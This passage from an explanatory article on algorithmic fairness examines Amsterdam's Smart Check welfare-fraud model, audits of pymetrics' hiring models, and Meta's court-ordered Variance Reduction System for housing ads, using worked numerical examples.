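$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Take 1,000 invented past cases, of which 480 were worth investigating:

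| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 208 | 1.30 |

Before weighting, 40% of Western cases and 60% of non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 48% in both groups. A mistake on an honest non-Western applicant now counts 1.3 times as much in training, so the model relies less on features that predicted a case worth investigating mainly because they were common among non-Western applicants. Each of Amsterdam's four weights moved in the same direction as its counterpart in the table.

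Unlike separate thresholds for each group, reweighting does not require the city to know an applicant's nationality when it makes a decision. Two people with the same 15 features get the same score. But the formula only equalises how often the label occurs between groups in the training data, so the city had to test whether it would also equalise wrong flags.

The city had some reason for caution. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that a researcher named Goedhart did at the City of Amsterdam and finished in October 2020. Goedhart compared several fairness algorithms and concluded that they do not always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

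### What the correction changed

On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationals. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it.

The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and this difference also grew after reweighting. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the disparity only because it had asked for results by parenthood.

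Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migration background might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The data the city shared with the journalists can't show whether this happened, because they cover eight characteristics only one at a time, not in combination.

There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of tampering and considers the results substantively the same.

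Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. A likely reason is that the non-Dutch applicants who dropped below the threshold were borderline cases, so the remaining flags in that group were more reliable. The Dutch applicants who rose above it were also borderline, and flags against Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and calls this result mathematically guaranteed, on the ground that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another when base rates differ. That is wrong, as the earlier example of an improved housing benefit model showed. In Amsterdam, better information could have narrowed all four gaps at once. Suppose it had let the original model find 40 more faulty applications per 1,000 Dutch applicants, without any new wrong flags, and avoid 20 wrong flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants:

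| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 12.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.1 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.8 points |

Reweighting adds no information about anybody, so it is much more likely to involve trade-offs than a better model is. Whether trade-offs occur still depends on the data, so the parents' position could have improved, and the only way to know was to measure it.

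### The pilot

The reweighted model began screening live applications in a 2023 pilot. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to the city's research platform. Applicants learned about the model from the application form and could opt out, but none did. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%).

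The bias had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged these same groups more often in the earlier test.

Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, also writes that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process. I put little weight on either comparison because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human results for the same applications.

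### Why the gap reversed

The published evidence explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

The excess of flags suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. About half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so a score of 0.56 meant roughly a 56% chance that a case was one of them. If only 10% of ordinary applications were worth investigating and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a chance of about 12%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but everyone faced the same threshold, so it cannot by itself explain why the wrong flags shifted towards Dutch applicants. It may have contributed if many Dutch applicants scored just above 0.56. The city could check this by counting the wrong flags that would remain in each group at a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. The journalists' totals are not detailed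 enough to calculate this.

Chance could explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrong flags for women and 92 for men. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in eight even if the model treated the two groups alike. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less likely explanation for that gap.

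The applicants may also have changed between 2021–22 and 2023, and laboratory experiments have shown that fairness often fails to carry over to a new population. The reweighting had already worked across one such change, from past investigations to ordinary applications. But that result may overstate how well it worked, because the city apparently tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias, which is a weaker test than using new ones.

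Finally, the standard for a "wrong" flag may have shifted. Experts had re-examined the earlier applications without consequences for anyone, but during the pilot, employees used a six-question checklist on live cases. If the employees judged one group more strictly than the experts had, the measured bias would change even if the model behaved as before. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, explains that the data alone cannot show whether a link between a personal characteristic and a label reflects a real difference or a faulty label. Labels could be faulty if, for example, investigators recorded honest mistakes by people with limited Dutch as fraud. To tell real differences from faulty labels, the city could have had two reviewers independently judge the same applications without seeing the applicant's nationality.

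### The decision to stop

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

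Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable and how to minimise it. The caseworkers would also fail the alderman's test, since Amsterdam's own analysis had found the manual process biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city returned to that process when it stopped using the model. Still, it had promised a fairer system and could not show that it had one, so it had little basis for continuing to use the model on live applications.

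Some critics would have opposed the model even with better evidence. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (Van Trigt, 2026). De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim, written for the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

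Amsterdam has since turned its attention to bias in its human investigations. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council from Groot Wassink, announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Because random checks don't depend on suspicion, they would show how often each group's cases contain errors, which neither the caseworkers' files nor Smart Check's training data could show. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

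## Pymetrics: hiring models trained to avoid adverse impact

Amsterdam tried to correct one model for one kind of decision, but a company that sells hiring software has to repeat that work for every client and job. Pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013, used this work as a selling point. Its white paper compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car and said the company proactively debiased each of its algorithms to comply with US employment rules (pymetrics, 2023). Harver now owns the platform, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026).

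Computer scientists from Northeastern University inspected pymetrics' training process in 2020 and found that it worked as the company described. A Stanford-led team later examined the company's models using about 4.2 million real applications and found adverse impact against Black applicants in roughly one in ten of the positions it could test.

### How pymetrics trained a model

Applicants play at least twelve online games adapted from psychology experiments. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust, and nobody wins or loses. Software turns each person's play into a list of numbers (64 of them in the version that the auditors read), and the model scores the applicant from these numbers alone. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built a model for each client:

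1. At least 50 current employees who do the job well play the games. Their results are the positive examples.
2. Pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of past players to approximate the people likely to apply.
3. A standard algorithm, the support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates the two sets of players.
4. Pymetrics runs the resulting model on a third set, the *bias group*. This typically contains more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group.
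5. A search repeats the training and the test with different combinations of features, looking for the model that predicts best with the least disparity.

Pymetrics typically labelled applicants above the 50th percentile "recommended" and those above the 70th "highly recommended". It deployed a model only if the impact ratio was above 0.8 at both cut-offs, for race and for gender. If no model passed, an analyst could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

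Suppose a model that uses all 64 features passes 56% of the White players in the bias group and 42% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.75. One feature, reaction speed, helps only slightly in identifying the client's good employees but differs a lot between the groups. Without it, the model passes 54% and 46%, a ratio of 0.85, and its accuracy drops from 74% to 73%. The search would reject the first model and could keep the second.

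This resembles the form of in-processing that sets a limit on the gap, except that the limit applies to the choice between finished models. The training algorithm never receives anyone's race or gender, and, as with Amsterdam's reweighted model, scoring an applicant doesn't require them either. But the model estimates how closely an applicant resembles the client's best current employees rather than how well the applicant would do the job.

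### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Pymetrics funded the Northeastern audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has posted the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement he signed as lead auditor. Four of the eight authors of the published paper worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

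The auditors read the source code and seven completed notebooks, the files in which pymetrics staff had built models for clients. Pymetrics had picked five at random from the previous six months. It supplied a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and that the training data contained no demographic information or obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. They also tested what would happen if a dishonest client supplied manipulated employee data, for instance from a workforce that is all of one group. In each case, either the search still found a model that passed the four-fifths rule or the code refused to continue.

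One weak point was that the software didn't stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. The auditors also found that some groups skipped more games or had more gaps in their results than others. Pymetrics filled these gaps with the median value, so the auditors tried other ways of filling them, and the model still passed.

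Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to considerable stated limits. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also did not audit the company's yearly re-tests of models already in use, so they never measured what happened to real applicants for a particular job.

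That last omission matters most, because the auditors had noticed a possible weakness that only such re-tests could reveal. The bias group consisted of people who had applied to other employers and volunteered their race and gender, so it might not resemble the applicants for a new job. The auditors took some reassurance from the company's statement that it re-tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

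The audit's reputation nevertheless grew, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountable AI done well. The audit deserves praise for its openness, since few companies let outsiders read their code and publish the results. But it tested the training process, and a client could easily have mistaken it for a test of outcomes.

### How pooled results hide a disparity

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined those outcomes. Pymetrics gave the researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022 and could not veto the research. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection. They don't know what each employer did next, but positions averaged 2,404 applications, and few employers would read them all.

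Across all positions, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is comfortably above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The company's own researchers had earlier published a similar result.

However, nobody applies to all positions together. US guidelines applied the four-fifths rule job by job, and pooling can hide a large disparity in one job. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs:

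| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75, against White applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.50, against Black applicants |
| Pooled | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.89, against White applicants |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, but the pooled figures pass it. White applicants even appear slightly worse off in the pooled figures. A Black applicant rejected for a finance job doesn't benefit when other people are hired for warehouse jobs.

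### Testing each position

Splitting the data creates a new problem, because small positions produce large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. If a group has *n* applicants and selection rate *s*, and the most selected group has *n′* applicants and selection rate *s′*, the test statistic is

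$$z=\frac{s'-s}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A value of 1.96 or more means that a gap this large, in either direction, would arise less than 5% of the time if both groups had the same chance of passing. In the finance job, *p̂* is 210/400 = 0.525 and *z* is 5.2, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants, 3 of 10 against 18 of 30, the ratio would still be 0.5 but *z* would be only 1.6.

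Across hundreds of these tests, some gaps will be significant by luck. The researchers' main results therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the *m* tests from the smallest p-value (the probability of so large a gap by chance) to the largest, and finds the last rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The test at that rank and all those ranked before it count as significant. This is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the flagged positions, to 5%.

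| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, corrected | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 136 (17.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 75 (8.5%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 46 (6.1%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 17 (1.9%) | 0.8% |

The uncorrected results are also useful because an employer with one job opening runs one test and has no reason to make it stricter to account for the vendor's hundreds of other positions. Bommasani and colleagues note that these results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the authorities can investigate employers selectively.

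The test compares each group with whichever group did best, and its formula does not account for luck in the top group's result, which would make all the other groups look worse. Such luck probably explains little of the result for Black applicants, because Hispanic applicants faced the same comparison and submitted nearly as many applications, yet the corrected test found adverse impact against them in only six positions.

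If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had passed at the same rate as the most selected group, pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. The researchers' plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, overstates one finding when it reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system "discriminated" against them. The 26% is a share of applications (the share of applicants is 31%), and adverse impact does not by itself establish discrimination.

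Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2020 audit had excluded groups that combine race and gender. The 44% is not directly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the top selection rate, which is the benchmark for every group.

### Cancelling out or thinning out

To explain the masking, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She told Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) that the team had found roughly this pattern.

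The published figures suggest that cancelling out was the smaller part of it. In the 82 affected positions, Black applicants missed out on 29 recommendations per 100 applications. Spread over all applications by Black applicants, that is 7 per 100. The pooled rate for Black applicants would have had to fall below 46.6% to fail the four-fifths rule, so a shortfall of this size could not have caused a failure even if no other position had favoured them. The whole pooled gap between Black and White applicants was 5.8 percentage points, so the remaining positions seem to have offset only a point or two. (This is a rough comparison, because White applicants were not the most selected group everywhere.)

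An auditor who looks only for jobs that favour opposite groups would therefore miss much of the problem. Even grouping positions by broad occupation was too coarse. Only architecture and engineering then had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Each employer also needs to know about its own jobs, and pooled figures are a poor guide to them. Yet official guidance on New York's audit law appears to have vendors merge data from several employers. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm, not the vendor, bears the legal risk, but a federal judge had already ruled that Workday, another vendor, can count as an employer under anti-discrimination law.

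The records give no race for about 60% of applicants. The researchers had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect their count to be too low. That is right for the number of positions and people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, so much of the missing data is probably concentrated among particular employers, whose positions may have been better or worse than the rest.

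### Why a model that passed in training can fail in use

A model that treated the bias group acceptably in the training test may not treat real applicants acceptably, even if the model never changes, because the applicants can differ from that group. Suppose a model for a trading job rewards risk-taking and passes 50% of White players and 45% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.9. Among the real applicants, most of the White applicants already work as traders, and most of the Black applicants come from a general graduate scheme. If the model passes 70% of the White applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.64.

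Pymetrics typically set the cut-off at the 50th percentile, but its models recommended about 58% of applicants. If the percentile refers to players in the company's database, this suggests that the real applicants for these jobs scored noticeably better than those players.

Pymetrics also used the same model for several jobs. The records contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, about three positions per model. A model that passed one test before its release could therefore assess several sets of applicants, and might meet the four-fifths rule with one set but not another.

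The search may also have contributed. With 10,000 people split equally between five racial categories, chance alone moves a measured ratio by about 0.03. Searching through many combinations of features tends to favour models whose measured ratio in the bias group is higher than their true ratio, so a model that barely exceeds 0.8 there could fall below it among new applicants. The auditors also saw in one notebook that some clients had asked for changes to the standard test.

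The available results don't show which of these explanations is right, but pymetrics could use its records to find out by rerunning the original test on the models behind the 82 positions. The difference would lie in the applicants if the models still passed, whereas a failure would mean that something went wrong before release.

Re-testing on real applicants should have caught many of these cases. The company's manual, as Wilson and colleagues quote it, describes a separate adverse impact test for each combination of position and location. Pymetrics therefore had a written procedure for the analysis that later exposed the problem. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how often the company followed it or whether it replaced any of the failing models. A yearly re-test also comes too late for applicants the model has already rejected.

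These findings do not establish that the disparities were unjustified. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability and did not test whether the games predict job performance, which an employer would need to show to defend the disparities as a business necessity. They also could not tell whether a different model would have worked as well for the employers with smaller disparities.

### Rejection by every employer

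When two employers use the same vendor, the second is less likely to notice strengths in an applicant that the first missed. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so some applicants received the identical score twice.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each application had independently had the average 42% chance of rejection. The researchers' more careful comparison, which uses each position's own rejection rate, also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

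For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and its designers made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, and even employers that don't share a vendor tend to reject the same weak candidates.

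The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers limited each person to models that had also assessed applicants to the same jobs, a person needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

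## Meta's housing ads: correcting outputs after training

Pymetrics tested its models before release and planned to re-test them once a year. Meta checks who sees a housing ad while it is running and adjusts its delivery if the audience drifts from a target mix. It built this system, the Variance Reduction System, under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Meta's paid reviewer and an independent test both found that the system meets its main targets, but the independent test also found that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

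### How a neutral ad gets a skewed audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults within 15 miles of a city, but Meta decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time a user is about to reach an advertising slot, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

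The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model predicts that women will click on an ad for a flat more often than men, more women will see it, even though the landlord asked to reach everybody. Competition can have a similar effect. If other advertisers bid heavily for women's attention, a modest bid will mostly win slots shown to men.

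Outsiders can't see Meta's predictions, but they can test its ad delivery by buying ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first *paired-ad tests*. Testers run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget but different content. If more men than usual are online that day, this affects both ads, so a difference in who sees them points to the platform's algorithm. The first tests found delivery skewed by sex and race, and later ones found skews in job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

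Meta had already tried restricting the inputs. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it barred housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. It also replaced its tool for finding users similar to an advertiser's existing customers with a version that ignored those three characteristics. Outside auditors found that the new tool's audiences were still demographically biased. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains why restricting inputs may not be enough. For example, women who have had few role models in physics may show less interest in physics jobs, and a system that predicts interest accurately will show them fewer of those jobs.

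### The settlement and the system it produced

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It was the first federal lawsuit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to stop using its customer-similarity tool for housing ads and build a system to correct their delivery. The Justice Department (2022) told the court that Meta admitted none of the allegations and that the settlement included no finding of liability.

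The system works in cycles:

1. Meta calculates the ad's *eligible ratio* for each group. This is the group's share of all the ad impressions (individual showings of any ad) that people in the target audience received in the past 30 days.
2. The ad runs without correction for a set number of impressions.
3. Meta calculates the *delivery ratio*, each group's share of this ad's impressions so far.
4. If the two ratios differ, the system starts raising the ad's value in some auctions and not in others.
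5. After another batch of impressions, Meta measures again and the system adjusts its strategy.

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use Facebook a lot. If an audience consists of 1,000 men who each saw 100 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 150, the eligible ratio is 40% men and 60% women.

The settlement calls the gap between the two ratios "variance", although it differs from the variance used in statistics. With *E* for the eligible ratio, *D* for the delivery ratio and *g* for each group,

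$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, but men have received 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio.

The system changes who sees a housing ad by applying a multiplier to its bid. Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of $10, an estimated action rate of 1% and a quality score of 0.03 for a certain user. Its total value is 0.13, and it loses to a shoe ad at 0.14. With a multiplier of 1.2, its value rises to 0.15 and it wins. The models that predict clicks and quality don't change, so this is a form of post-processing.

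Meta says that its system, unlike one with separate group thresholds, never receives an individual's age, gender or estimated race. It receives a numerical summary of the content and ads the user has interacted with, plus the latest group totals for the ad. Meta trained it by trial and error in simulations to find which boosts reduce variance for which kinds of user. Meta acknowledges that the summaries are likely to correlate somewhat with group membership, and they must carry some information about it, because otherwise the boosts could not shift the mix in a chosen direction.

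Users report their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surname and postcode. The method gives a probability for each racial group, and Meta assigns a person to the most likely group if that probability is at least 50%. This will misclassify some people, such as a Black resident of a mostly white area whose surname is common among white Americans. Imana and colleagues warn that such errors can make disparities look smaller than they are.

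Meta also designed the system to reduce variance whether the cause is demographic patterns, competition from other ads or chance, so nobody has to decide whether a particular disparity is justified. That would be very hard to do for every housing ad on Facebook.

### What the reviewer checked

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within each limit. These are the final targets:

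| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and race. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the targets also don't cover combinations of the two, such as Black women.

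A 10% limit can also allow a large loss for a small group. Suppose Black users account for 12% of eligible impressions but receive 2% of an ad's impressions, while white users' share rises from 60% to 70%. The variance is exactly 10%, so the ad passes, even though Black users receive one-sixth of their baseline share.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verifies compliance. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse has broad powers on paper. According to the Justice Department, Meta must hand over any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court can settle disputes about it. In practice, as Imana and colleagues describe it, Meta sends Guidehouse a table every four months. The table lists each ad's eligible and actual impressions by group, along with Meta's own variance figures. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and counts how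 many ads meet the limits. It reported a difference of zero percent between its results and Meta's. In a July 2023 update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that Guidehouse had confirmed its compliance.

This check would catch an arithmetic error or a missed target, but not a wrong impression count or a poor estimate of race, because both calculations start from the same table. Guidehouse also used synthetic data to examine how much the results might depend on sampling, the cut-off for estimating race and the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy. But according to Imana and colleagues, Meta has not told the reviewer the strength of its privacy guarantee, which determines how much noise is needed.

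The reviewer also receives no cost data and doesn't run test ads. So it can confirm that an ad's impressions were divided in roughly the right proportions, but it can't tell whether housing ads reached anyone who would otherwise have missed them.

### An independent test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ad method to answer that second question. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men.

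Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers took Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, so that a viewer's region revealed their race. There were 36 pairs, one for each combination of the six ads, two characteristics and three audiences. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day.

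In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This method is partly circular because it assumes the system works. However, the resulting baseline of 42% Black and 58% white viewers is close to the 43% and 57% they calculated separately from the number of uploaded voters Meta matched to real accounts. The hair ad also shows the effect without any estimated baseline. About 60–65% of its impressions went to Black users without the system and 43–44% with it.

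Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users, and variance stayed above 10%. This suggests that Meta applies a much weaker correction where no court requires one, but the evidence is limited because they tested only one ad on three audiences.

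### Fewer people for the same money

Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are almost the same finding, since reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Meta's paper says that the multipliers do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the final price also depends on the competing ads. That can be true of a single auction but misleading about a whole campaign. A boosted ad wins some slots it would otherwise have lost to stronger competitors and gives up others it would have won easily, so the slots it gets are probably more expensive.

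The hair ad also showed signs of levelling down. In four of its six comparisons, *both* groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other did not gain as much. Six comparisons with one product are weak evidence, and the two copies of each ad went to different people, so some of the difference may come from other advertisers' bids. Still, simulations of simplified ad markets had predicted the same problem, and the settlement doesn't prevent it. Suppose a housing ad reaches 600 white and 400 Black users without correction, and 390 of each with it. If the baseline is half white and half Black, the variance falls from 10% to zero, but 10 fewer Black users see the ad.

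Requiring that an ad's total audience not shrink would prevent this outcome. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements explicitly address levelling down, and they identify two other gaps in the terms.

The targets count impressions rather than people. If the baseline is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, would show that it reached 100 men and only one woman.

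The targets also count every ad equally, whether it gets a thousand impressions or a million. Up to 19% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10% limit for race, and the targets would let Meta choose the largest ones. The researchers estimated the possible effect using data Meta publishes on 32,867 US political ads from 2024. Exempting the largest 19% would leave 78.9% of all impressions uncorrected, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. Impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ones. There is also no evidence that Meta exempts large advertisers, and the Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads. Guidehouse could probably settle this by using the table it already receives to check whether the ads that miss the limits are unusually large.

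### A simpler way to balance an audience

The researchers then tested whether the higher cost was unavoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, possibly because each campaign could still be shown to the cheapest viewers within its group.

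A landlord could not easily copy this method, because it requires knowing everyone's race and sex, and Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender. Meta could split the budgets itself, using the race estimates it already makes. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so Meta would still have to measure delivery and adjust the split. Imana and colleagues present the method as proof that a better system is possible, not as a finished replacement for the current one.

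### After June 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, from November 2025, has no entry after January 2023, so by then neither side seems to have asked the judge to settle a dispute about Meta's data. Both records are too old to show whether the parties extended the agreement or whether Meta still runs the system.

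If the agreement ended on schedule, its numerical targets no longer apply to Meta, though the Fair Housing Act still does. Housing ads would then be in the same position as job and credit ads, for which the paired test found little correction. Anyone with an advertising account could check by repeating the test's 36 pairs of ads, which would cost $1,440 at $20 an ad.

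## UK police face search: testing error rates by group

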